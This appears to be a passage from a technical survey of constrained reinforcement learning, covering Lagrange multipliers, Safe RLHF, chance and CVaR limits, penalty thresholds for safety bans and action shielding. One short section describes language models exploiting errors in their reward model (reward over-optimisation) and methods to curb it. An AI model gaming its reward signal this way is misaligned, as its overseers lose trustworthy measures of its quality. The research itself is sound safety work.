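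"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares CPO with TRPO and PPO, each run both without constraints and with Lagrange multipliers. The unconstrained agents could perform well on the tasks without behaving safely. CPO did worse than the Lagrangian agents, reversing an earlier result. These experiments are important for choosing between constrained algorithms, but they did not include agents with carefully tuned fixed penalty weights, so they provide little evidence about whether constraints work better than good penalties.

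Multipliers can oscillate, and they can also grow without bound if the agent cannot meet a limit. To demonstrate this, Roy and colleagues trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. By the time the requirement changed, an ordinary multiplier had grown so large that learning broke down and performance collapsed.

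To prevent this, they made the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. Each constraint k has an adjustable number zₖ, and its weight is

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)),

where the sum covers all the constraints and a₀ determines the remaining weight, which goes to the main reward. A constraint can still dominate training, but the updates no longer grow without limit. The disadvantage is that unmet constraints can take almost all the weight away from the task. This is why the agent with five requirements stopped making progress, and why letting the constraint on task success support the main reward helped.

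*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes similar problems in a DeepMind project on simulated robots, which had to achieve a minimum success rate while using as little energy as possible. The researchers found that training could be highly unstable. They too normalised the multipliers, and they reduced the oscillations by training one network for many different limits, with the limits given as inputs.

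Ramirez and colleagues see such difficulties as reasons to develop better constrained methods. They note that a multiplier that keeps growing can be a useful warning that the requirement may be impossible to meet. They acknowledge that meeting a limit on training data does not guarantee meeting it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness. Constrained methods are already practical in some large problems, and Ramirez and colleagues cite work on image classification with sparse networks and on fairness across 100 subgroups.

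### Limits in language model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which arises because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Crowdworkers first judge whether each answer is safe in all of 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, whose score should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

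Dai and colleagues initially write the goal as maximising expected reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because guaranteeing this for all possible answers is difficult, they replace it with a limit on the average:

E[C(y,x)] + d ≤ 0,

where C(y,x) is the cost of answer y to prompt x and d is a margin that the designer chooses. They train the model with an adaptive multiplier for this limit.

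This limit is harder to interpret than a limit on an indicator cost, which is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. A limit on an indicator cost is the permitted share of harmful answers. Here, an average cost of −0.4 could come from ten answers that each score −0.4, or from nine harmless answers at −1 and a harmful one at 5. But an indicator cost may be harder to learn from. Dai and colleagues found that using the scores of a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than using their cost model.

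Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added these to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players.

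These gains combine the effects of the constraint, the separate labels, the new prompts and the repeated training. To isolate the effect of the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared the answers. This is evidence for adaptive weights in practice, but a fixed weight outside the seven tested could still do better.

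A separate line of work uses constraints to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training should increase a reward only up to a critical value, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). To apply this idea with a single reward model, the 2025 paper first trains agents to maximise that model's score and compares the results with those of a "gold" model, which stands in for true quality. This comparison shows where higher scores stop reflecting real improvements. The constrained agent must then reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original language model, measured by KL divergence.

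Here the limit has no meaning that people could agree on in advance. It comes from an experiment and applies only to one reward model, so it is no easier to choose than a weight. A fixed weight can also express the goal. If each response counts as a single decision, a KL penalty with the right coefficient has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy is the constrained solution. The constraint only saves the designer from searching for the coefficient.

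Later papers on Safe RLHF focus on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides two algorithms that provably converge to the best policy within the limits. They treat a conversation as a discounted CMDP with no fixed length, whereas Dai and colleagues considered only single answers, and they use human preferences without fitting a reward model. The amount of training and human feedback they need grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

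An algorithm that converges can still violate the limits during training. To learn from human feedback without a reward model, some of these methods must also try slightly altered policies, which may themselves be harmful. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used in training, including the altered ones, to meet all the harmlessness limits, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. This addresses Ray and colleagues' concern about safety during training, but a policy that meets a limit on expected cost can still give harmful answers to some prompts.

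## The view that safety limits must hold in every run, not on average

A limit on expected cost guarantees little about any single run. In the two-room example, half of all runs under the optimal policy cost 0.9 and the other half cost nothing, so the average meets the limit of 0.45 even though half the runs exceed it. Some researchers therefore want a safety limit to apply to each run, since a good run does not undo the harm from a bad one. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a self-driving car, which has to keep its passengers safe on every trip, and a trading strategy, which faces the market only once. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electric car that must never run out of charge before it reaches a charging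 station.

### Realised and expected occupancy

The realised occupancy of a run records how that run actually spent its time:

d̂(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The occupancy measure d is the expected value of d̂. For a concave objective F, Jensen's inequality gives

E[F(d̂)] ≤ F(E[d̂]) = F(d),

so the average score of single runs is never higher than the score of the expected occupancy. If F is linear, the two are equal, which is why the distinction does not matter for summed reward.

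In the two-room example, the expected occupancy under the coin toss has a state entropy of 0.949. But each run visits only one of the rooms and has an entropy of 0.325, the same as under a deterministic policy. The coin toss therefore doesn't increase entropy for a designer who has only one run.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, call F(d) the infinite-trials objective. Their finite-trials objective is the expected score of the average realised occupancy over n runs. With two runs of the coin toss, the agent has a one-in-two chance of seeing both rooms, and the expected entropy rises to 0.637. For runs of fixed length, they bound the score lost by optimising the infinite-trials objective instead of the finite-trials one. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

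They also suggested that the difference would fade in runs without an end. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, disprove this with an environment that has the same structure as the two-room example. Their objective is to minimise Σ d(s)², another measure of even coverage. For the coin toss with a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.415 for the expected occupancy and 0.82 for every single run. They prove that the gap for K runs is at least

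(c / 2K) × (sum of the variances of the realised occupancies),

where c measures how strongly the objective curves. In this example c = 2 and the bound is exact, so the gap is 0.405/K.

In both papers, Mutti and colleagues list limits on expected cost among the problems that the number of runs does not affect. This is correct for expected cost, which is linear, but the actual runs may exceed the limit. If the agent tosses a fair coin in each of 100 runs of the two-room example, the average cost exceeds the 0.45 limit with probability 46%. The excess is usually small, about 0.04, whereas a single run that exceeds the limit does so by 0.45.

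### Randomising within a run

Two policies with the same expected occupancy can produce very different occupancies in individual runs. The machine in the earlier example runs fast, at cost 1, or slow, at cost 0, with an average cost limit of 1/2. If it picks a speed by coin toss at the start and keeps it, half of the runs have an average cost of 1. If it tosses the coin at every step, the long-run average cost of a run is 1/2 with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost of the step-by-step policy still varies between runs because early steps count for more, but its standard deviation is only 0.11, compared with 0.5 for the policy that keeps one speed.

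Santos and colleagues prove a general version for long-run averages. In a unichain environment, a stationary policy's visitation frequencies equal their expected values in almost every run, so the number of runs makes no difference to any bounded, continuous objective. A stationary policy that randomises at each step is therefore safer there than a mixture that picks one policy at the start and follows it for ever. In the two-room example, both produce the same runs because the agent chooses only once.

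Adding a little noise to their test environments, so that the agent could reach any state from any other, closed the gap for long-run averages but not for discounted objectives. Even for averages, the gap can take many steps to close. If a fault returned the agent in the two-room example to the start with probability 1/1,000 per step, the environment would be unichain, but in about 90% of runs the agent would still spend its first 100 steps after the choice in a single room.

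### Why one run may require memory

Policies with memory can do better than memoryless ones when the objective depends on the realised occupancy, but not when it depends only on the expected occupancy. Suppose a robot has to inspect two side rooms equally often and returns to a hall after each visit. If it sees only its current state, it has no record of which room it inspected last. Its best option is to choose a room at random with equal probability, so in half of the runs it inspects the same room on its first two visits. A robot that counts its steps can alternate. If a jammed door sometimes forces it into the wrong room, it also has to remember which rooms it actually reached.

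Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that in some discounted environments a policy that counts steps beats every stationary policy, and one with full memory beats every policy that only counts steps.

Mutti and colleagues (2023) show that when the best action depends on earlier events, the best memoryless policy has to randomise, so some of its runs turn out badly. A policy with full memory does not need to randomise. Their proof treats the whole history as the state and gives a reward of F(d̂) at the last step and none before it. This is an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Under a limit on expected cost, however, no policy does better than the coin toss, even with memory.

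In their 2022 experiments, they computed optimal policies for both objectives in three very small environments and simulated 1,000 runs of each. In a six-step exploration task, the policy with memory visited all states equally often in every run. In a twelve-step imitation task, it matched the expert exactly every time. The policies optimal for the expected occupancy failed to do so in some runs. The environments were deliberately simple, so these results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

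Storing the whole history is cumbersome, so Santos and colleagues store running totals instead. A visit to a state-action pair at step t adds γᵗ to that pair's total, and after H steps the agent receives a score based on all the totals. An optimal policy for this shortened problem is within 8Lγᴴ of the optimum for endless runs, where L is the limit on how quickly the objective can change. For γ = 0.9 and H = 100, that is about 0.0002L. The totals are easy to update, but with a discount factor of 0.9 no two histories have the same totals, so the number of possible states still grows exponentially with H.

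Finding the best policy for one run is NP-hard, even with a smooth convex objective. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target k:

1. Make each number a state. The agent passes through the states in order and either includes the number or leaves it out.
2. Weight the choices so that the discounting cancels and the realised occupancy gives the sum of the included numbers.
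3. Minimise the expected value of (sum − k)². It is zero only if every run hits the target exactly, which is possible only if a suitable subset exists.

No subset of 3, 5 and 8 sums to 10. But including each number with probability 10/16 gives an expected sum of 10, so an objective based on expected occupancy would be trivial to satisfy.

Exact solutions are infeasible for large problems, so Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each action and concentrates on the promising ones. They compared it with a random policy and the optimal policy for expected occupancy. The tests included three standard environments (FrozenLake, Taxi and MountainCar) and a few small examples. The table gives the average score of single runs. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

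| Task | Random policy | Best for expected occupancy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
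| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Lowest worst-case cost, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search did best in every task except imitation in Taxi, where it tied. The policy optimal for expected occupancy was often only slightly better than acting at random, especially in exploration. Each result is an average over only ten runs. Tree search also needs a simulator of the environment and 4,000 simulated continuations per step.

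### Four kinds of limit

A designer who cares about individual runs does not have to demand that every run be safe. Let D be the total cost of a run and b the budget. There are four common limits:

- An expected-cost limit requires E[D] ≤ b.
- A chance constraint requires P(D > b) ≤ α, so at most a share α of runs may exceed the budget.
- A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) requires the average cost of the worst share β of runs to be at most b.
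- An almost-sure limit requires P(D ≤ b) = 1.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give the standard formula for the tail average:

CVaR(D) = min over t of [ t + E[max(D − t, 0)] / β ].

In the two-room example, D is 0.9 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The table uses a budget of 0.45 and sets α and β to 10%.

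| Limit | Permitted values of p | Highest normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | up to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Chance constraint | up to 0.1 | 0.09 |
| CVaR | up to 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Almost sure | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.05, half of the worst tenth of runs go left, so the average cost of that tenth is 0.45. If α and β are equal, a CVaR limit implies both the chance constraint and the expected-cost limit. The chance constraint does not imply the expected-cost limit, because it does not depend on how far a run exceeds the budget. If the left room cost ten times as much, the chance constraint would still allow p = 0.1, with an expected cost of 0.9. The expected-cost limit would then require p ≤ 0.05, and the CVaR limit would require p ≤ 0.005.

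Researchers use the name CVaR for different quantities. Jiang and colleagues use it for a limit on the expected excess, E[max(D − b, 0)], which averages over all runs instead of only the worst ones. Lee and colleagues use the standard formula but apply it to single-step rewards, weighted by expected occupancy, instead of to the total for a run. This makes the problem easier to solve with standard algorithms and suits applications in which a single bad step matters. However, their measure cannot distinguish a machine that alternates between fast and slow from one that draws a speed at the start, because on average half of the steps are fast in both cases. The worst tenth of runs have a long-run average cost of 1/2 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

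A designer can turn a chance constraint into an expected-cost limit by counting only the first unsafe event in each run. The designer adds a flag to the state that records whether an unsafe event has occurred, and sets the cost to 1 at the first one and 0 at every other step. If runs eventually end and there is no discounting, each run's total cost is either 1 or 0, so the expected cost is the probability that a run contains an unsafe event. A limit of 0.01 then means that at most 1% of runs contain one. If the constraint is on the cost accumulated over a run, the state must also record the cost so far, and the step that first takes it over the limit is treated as the unsafe event.

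This equality does not hold with discounting. With γ = 0.9, an accident at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the expected cost, so an agent could meet the limit by postponing accidents. Assigning a cost of 1 to every unsafe step without discounting still bounds the probability of harm, but the bound may be far too strict, since one run with 100 unsafe steps counts as much as 100 runs with one each.

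Because a chance constraint is an expected-cost limit on a larger state space, its optimal policy may also have to randomise, as it does in the two-room example, where p = 0.1. Jiang and colleagues prove that if every run over the budget receives the same total penalty, the optimal policy also solves a chance-constrained problem for some α. However, the designer chooses only the penalty, which then determines α. As with other randomised solutions, no fixed penalty makes p = 0.1 the only optimal choice in the two-room example.

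### Tracking the remaining budget

An almost-sure limit does not require randomisation. Once the state includes the remaining budget, the designer can remove every action that might lead to exceeding it and maximise reward over the rest. In a problem of fixed length, the designer can find these actions by working backwards from the last step. A combination of state and remaining budget is safe if at least one action is certain to lead to another safe combination. The remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

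Suppose a robot makes five crossings and can take a shortcut each time. Each shortcut saves a minute but causes one unit of damage with probability 1/2, and the budget is two units. A limit on expected damage allows four shortcuts, but a robot that takes four exceeds the budget in 5 out of 16 runs, or about 31%. If the robot must stay within the budget in every run and chooses its shortcuts in advance, it can take only two. A robot that tracks the damage and stops taking shortcuts after the second unit also never exceeds the budget, and it takes 3.56 shortcuts on average. Its runs average less than half a minute longer than those of the robot that takes four.

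Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this approach for learning agents. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the state includes the remaining budget, and the agent receives the usual reward until it overspends, after which the reward is minus infinity. Any policy that overspends with positive probability then has an expected reward of minus infinity, so an optimal policy avoids overspending if possible. The agent can update the budget by subtracting each cost, so it does not have to learn how the budget changes. Yu and colleagues' method instead caps the penalty for each further violation and allows temporary overspending.

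Jiang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a penalty that grows with the cost of a run. As the penalty weight goes to infinity, the problem becomes maximising expected reward subject to a cost limit that holds almost surely. For training, they use a finite weight and add the cost so far to the inputs of two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC. In DQN, they reduce the weight by 5% whenever the highest-cost recent run stays within the limit, down to a set minimum. They report better reward, better compliance or both compared with leading constrained methods on several benchmarks. Reducing the weight can make the agent less cautious, but because the weight is finite, the theorem doesn't guarantee that every run is safe.

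An almost-sure limit may also be impossible to meet. If going right in the two-room example led to the left room once in a million runs, every policy would sometimes exceed the budget of 0.45. A chance constraint or a CVaR limit at 10% would still be easy to meet. The designer then has to specify how rare violations must be. Even when safe actions exist, finding them requires knowing every outcome with positive probability, and an agent that learns from experience may never have seen the rare ones.

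### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In language model training, each prompt is a starting state and each answer can be treated as a run. Safe RLHF limits the average cost over all prompts and answers, and it gives harmless answers negative costs. Peng and colleagues, who developed the training method Rectified Policy Optimization, point out that safe answers to some prompts can then offset unsafe answers to others.

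Suppose, for example, that 60% of prompts are coding questions, whose answers have a cost of −2, and 40% ask how to break into a house. A full answer to a break-in question has reward 6 and cost 3, while a refusal has reward 1 and cost −1. If the model always answers the break-in questions in full, the average cost is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0, which meets a limit of zero. Adaptive multipliers do not prevent this, because the same multiplier applies to all prompts. With a multiplier of 1, a full answer to a break-in question scores 6 − 3 = 3 and a refusal scores 1 − (−1) = 2, so training favours the full answer.

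With a separate limit for each prompt, answers to coding questions can no longer offset burglary advice, but the limit still averages over different answers to the same prompt. If the model gives a full answer to a burglary prompt with probability q, the expected cost is 3q − (1 − q), so a limit of zero allows q up to 1/4. The designer can rule out full answers by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a harmless answer has cost 0 instead of −1. The expected cost is then 3q, and a limit of zero requires q = 0.

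If a cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if the cost is zero with probability 1, so an expected-cost limit of zero is also an almost-sure limit. For a language model, the guarantee still depends on the learned cost model, which may give a harmful answer a negative score.

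## When a penalty can and cannot encode a hard safety constraint

If costs are never negative, an expected-cost limit of zero is a total ban on incurring cost. This case most favours a fixed reward. If the agent can obey the ban, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy obey it, and the designer needs neither a changing reward nor a randomised policy. The four views lead to different practical advice when the limit is above zero, when some risk is unavoidable, or when the designer knows too little to choose the penalty.

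### Bans that the agent can obey

As with a remaining budget, deleting every action that might lead to a violation leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimum. A limit of zero creates no new corners on the occupancy polytope, because the zero-cost policies form a face of it, and every corner of a face is also a corner of the polytope.

A finite penalty can have the same effect as deletion. Let V be the highest normalised reward of any policy that obeys the ban. A deterministic policy that breaks it has some reward R and some expected cost C above zero, and it does worse than the best obedient policy if the weight w on cost satisfies

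w > (R − V) / C.

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest of these ratios, w\*, is finite. If all the ratios are negative, we set w\* to zero. For any w above w\*, every optimal deterministic policy obeys the ban. Every optimal stochastic policy does too, because its occupancy measure is an average of the occupancy measures of optimal deterministic policies. In the two-room example, the only policy that breaks the ban is "always left", whose ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so any weight above 1 works. Increasing the weight further does no harm in theory, since a policy that obeys the ban never incurs the penalty.

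### Formal thresholds

Calculating w\* from this formula requires solving the constrained problem first. Two papers derive sufficient penalties from less information, assuming that the environment is deterministic and that failure follows soon after it becomes inevitable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses the term "irrecoverable" for states such as a car being so fast and so close to a pedestrian that it will hit them even if it brakes immediately. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as collisions, but does not have to list the irrecoverable ones. In the penalised problem, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Let h be the largest number of steps between an action that makes a violation inevitable and the violation itself, and let rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

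1. After such an action, the agent earns at most r_max for h steps and −C from then on. Its total is at most [r_max(1 − γʰ) − Cγʰ] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The safe action is therefore better whenever C > (r_max − r_min) / γʰ − r_max.

The published threshold uses the exponent H\*, which counts steps from the first irrecoverable state and so omits the step that leads into it. The exponent should be H\* + 1. For γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and H\* = 1, this correction raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.23. The difference is small when γ is close to 1.

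In the two-room example, h is 1 and the formula gives C > 0.11. Replacing the left room's reward of 1 with −C is the same as putting a weight of 1 + C on cost, so C > 0.11 means a weight above 1.11. This is higher than the exact threshold of 1 because the formula covers the case where the start state gives a reward of 1, but here it gives 0.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, charge a single penalty p when the agent fails, after which the run ends. Their central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. They assume that an agent outside the kernel can put off failure for at most T steps. Their sufficient condition for discrete time is

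p > [ R_out (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ.

Here R_out is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, r_out is the highest reward for an action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, and r_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel. If the penalty is above this threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and solves the constrained problem. The penalty has to be larger if the agent can keep earning rewards after it fails.

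The smallest sufficient penalty can depend heavily on the rest of the reward, as Massiani and colleagues showed with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for resting at the target point and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target position at any speed, it could collect rewards on a course that ended in failure, and the penalty had to reach 111. A reward function that subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136, because some safe states then had lower value than some states from which failure was unavoidable.

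### Limits above zero

None of these results applies when the limit is strictly between zero and the cost of the unconstrained optimum. When the solution has to randomise, any penalty that makes it optimal also makes other policies optimal. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that permit some risk.

A designer can still choose a penalty large enough to guarantee that the limit holds, but the agent may then give up reward that the limit would have allowed. For a limit that lets at most a share α of runs exceed a budget b, Jiang and colleagues prove that a penalty weight of at least

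(reward at stake) / (αb)

is sufficient if the state records the cost so far. The reward at stake is the difference between the best reward without any limit and the best reward when every run must stay within the budget. With the two-room example's normalised values, a budget of 0.45 and α = 10%, the bound is 0.9 / 0.045 = 20. At that weight the agent never goes left, although the limit would let it do so in 10% of runs.

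### Large rewards, rare harms and delay

The threshold for the penalty weight is proportional to the reward at stake. If the left room gave a reward of 5 per step instead of 1, the weight on cost would have to exceed 5. A designer who later adds a bonus for speed has to recheck the penalty, whereas a ban stated as a constraint needs no change.

Rare harms also raise the threshold. Suppose an action gains 1 unit of reward but breaks the ban with probability q, and a safe alternative gains nothing. Ignoring discounting, the penalty must exceed 1/q to make the safe alternative better. If the harm occurs once in a million uses, the penalty must exceed a million times the gain. The threshold is finite in every finite environment, but a designer cannot calculate it without a lower bound on the probability of harm.

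Discounting weakens a penalty when the harm comes long after the action that causes it. With γ = 0.99, a harm 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, of its undiscounted value, so the penalty must be about 152 times as large as for an immediate harm. A limit on discounted cost has the same problem, since the agent can meet it by postponing the harm. A limit of exactly zero avoids this, since the discounted cost is zero only if the harm never happens. Discounting can also mislead a designer who cares about long-run averages. Yu and colleagues note that meeting a limit on discounted cost does not ensure that the average cost meets its own limit.

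Massiani and colleagues calculate the exact effect of delay for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the edge. Rewards at time t are weighted by e^(−t/τ), so τ measures how far ahead the robot looks. With τ = 1, a shelf of length 1 and a speed of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and 295 if it lasts 5 units.

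Looking further ahead reduces this effect but can create another. As τ grows, the robot gives more weight to the losses on its way along the shelf, which makes falling more attractive. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold rises towards 6. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest sign of failure, so if one doomed state leads to another, the penalty belongs on the first. In the shelf example, the robot would be penalised for leaving the edge instead of for hitting the ground.

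Jiang and colleagues cancel the discounting by dividing a penalty at step t by γᵗ, so that a violation reduces the return by the same amount whenever it happens. The reward then depends on the step number, which the designer has to add to the state. The penalties also become very large in long runs. This correction is unnecessary when harm follows quickly. Thomas and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and predict ten steps ahead, so discounting raises the required penalty by only about a tenth.

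### When some risk is unavoidable

Suppose a robot has to cross one of two bridges. The first collapses with probability 1%. The second collapses with probability 3% but saves some time. If the constraint requires a collapse probability of zero, no policy satisfies it, and a solver reports that the problem is infeasible. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty of w per collapse, the solver always returns a policy. The robot takes the safer bridge if 0.02w exceeds the value of the time saved, and the riskier one otherwise.

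Before deployment, a report of infeasibility is more useful than a penalty. The designer learns that the requirement is impossible and can reinforce a bridge, cancel the task or accept a stated level of risk. With a penalty, a collapse could mean that the penalty was too small or that the ban was impossible to obey, and the designer has to calculate the lowest achievable risk separately to find out which. Once the robot is at the bridges, however, it has to act, and the penalty at least gives it a way to choose.

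Massiani and colleagues expect their results to hold in random environments if the viability kernel is replaced by the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the random outcomes. If that set is empty, they suggest limiting the risk of failure instead of forbidding failure entirely, and they expect a penalty to harm performance.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments, which they did not test. They call an action safe if the agent can keep the probability of a later violation below p. After any other action, they assume that a violation follows within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, their inequality for the penalty has a solution only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they also state that q cannot exceed p, which would rule out every penalty. A penalty can work only if the risk of every action is either below p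 or well above it. Where risk varies continuously, the outline does not provide a threshold.

### Approximate policies and learned costs

The thresholds guarantee that an optimal policy is safe, but training usually stops short of an optimal policy. Suppose it comes within ε of the highest penalised value. By the definition of w\*, no policy's reward minus w\* times its cost exceeds V. A policy whose reward minus w times its cost is at least V − ε must therefore satisfy

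expected cost ≤ ε / (w − w\*).

In the two-room example with w = 2 and ε = 0.09, the agent may still go left in 10% of runs. Raising w to 10 reduces this to about 1.1%. A larger penalty helps in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

Even with a penalty above the threshold, a policy that breaks the ban can rank above one that obeys it. If the example had a third room with cost 0 and reward −0.1 per step, and w were still 2, a policy that always chose that room would obey the ban and have a value of −0.09. A policy that went left in 5% of runs and right in the others would break the ban but have a higher value, −0.045. If training had found only these two policies, the penalised reward would favour the one that breaks the ban.

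Thomas and colleagues extend their guarantee to learned models of the environment. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, which they assume always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least r_min / (1 − γ) under this pessimistic calculation, the action with the highest value is safe. Far from familiar states, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

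Their working algorithm departs from the theory. It represents uncertainty with several neural networks and averages their predictions, because taking the worst case was too cautious in practice. It also estimates r_min and r_max from the data and recalculates C during training. It was tested on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one task, touching the ground with the head. Its rewards matched or exceeded those of model-free safety methods, and it reduced violations to a fraction of theirs but did not eliminate them. Higher values of C reduced violations further but slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy or the value function.

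Errors in the cost function are harder to correct. If a learned cost model assigns zero cost to a harmful state, multiplying that cost by a larger penalty weight still gives zero. An explicit constraint that uses the same model also counts visits to that state as zero cost.

### Removing actions and putting safety first

Removing dangerous actions, often called shielding, avoids the need for a penalty. In a finite environment the designer can find these actions as follows:

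1. Mark the failure states as unsafe.
2. Remove every action that has any chance of leading to an unsafe state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left as unsafe, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

The procedure requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. Blocking only the actions that lead directly to failure is not enough. In the car example, by the time an action leads directly to failure, it is too late to brake. If the procedure removes every action from the start state, no policy can guarantee safety.

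Once the dangerous actions are removed, even a badly trained agent cannot break the ban. They should be removed before training, because a filter added afterwards keeps the agent safe but may leave it repeatedly attempting a blocked route. In large environments, designers rarely know all the possible transitions, so they must estimate them. Thomas and colleagues list methods that add a layer to correct unsafe actions, draw new actions until one looks acceptable, or hand control to a backup policy when the risk seems high. The reliability of these methods depends on how accurately they estimate danger.

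Lexicographic priority, which puts any reduction in expected cost ahead of reward, has the same effect as a ban whenever the agent can obey the ban. With the two bridges, it picks the safer one however long the detour, and would do so even if the risks were 1% and 1.0001%, which few designers would want. It also requires exact estimates, because a tiny error in the estimated risk can break a tie and exclude the best policy. Allowing a small tolerance solves both problems, but the tolerance then acts as a cost limit above zero.

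An infinite penalty, as used in methods that track a remaining budget, can be set without knowing the rewards. But if every policy has some risk of violating the constraint, they all have an expected return of minus infinity, so the agent cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk.

| Method | What the designer or agent must know | Result if no policy can obey the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | The reward at stake, and how rare and how delayed the harm can be | A trade-off between risk and reward |
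| Infinite penalty | Which outcomes are possible | All policies tie |
| Removing actions | Which outcomes are possible | No permitted action at the start |
| Lexicographic priority | The exact risk of each policy | The lowest risk at any price |

An adaptive Lagrange multiplier can find a sufficient finite penalty without a formula. Under a ban, the expected cost is never below the limit of zero, so the multiplier never falls. In the two-room example with a step size of 1, the agent violates the ban twice by going left, which raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.8. The penalty is then large enough that the agent always goes right, without the oscillation that occurs with a limit of 0.45. If an approximate policy kept making occasional mistakes, the multiplier would keep rising.

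### The data cost of exact satisfaction

If the agent has to learn how the environment behaves, meeting a limit exactly takes more data than nearly meeting it. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, measure the difference for discounted problems with S states and A actions. The learner can ask a simulator for a random next state after any state-action pair. Under relaxed feasibility, its policy may exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, the policy must meet the limit. In both cases its reward must be within ε of the optimum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples required are

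relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy beats the limit, measured in discounted totals. The first number is the same as for a problem with no constraint at all. They also prove a lower bound that matches the second, so no better algorithm can close the gap.

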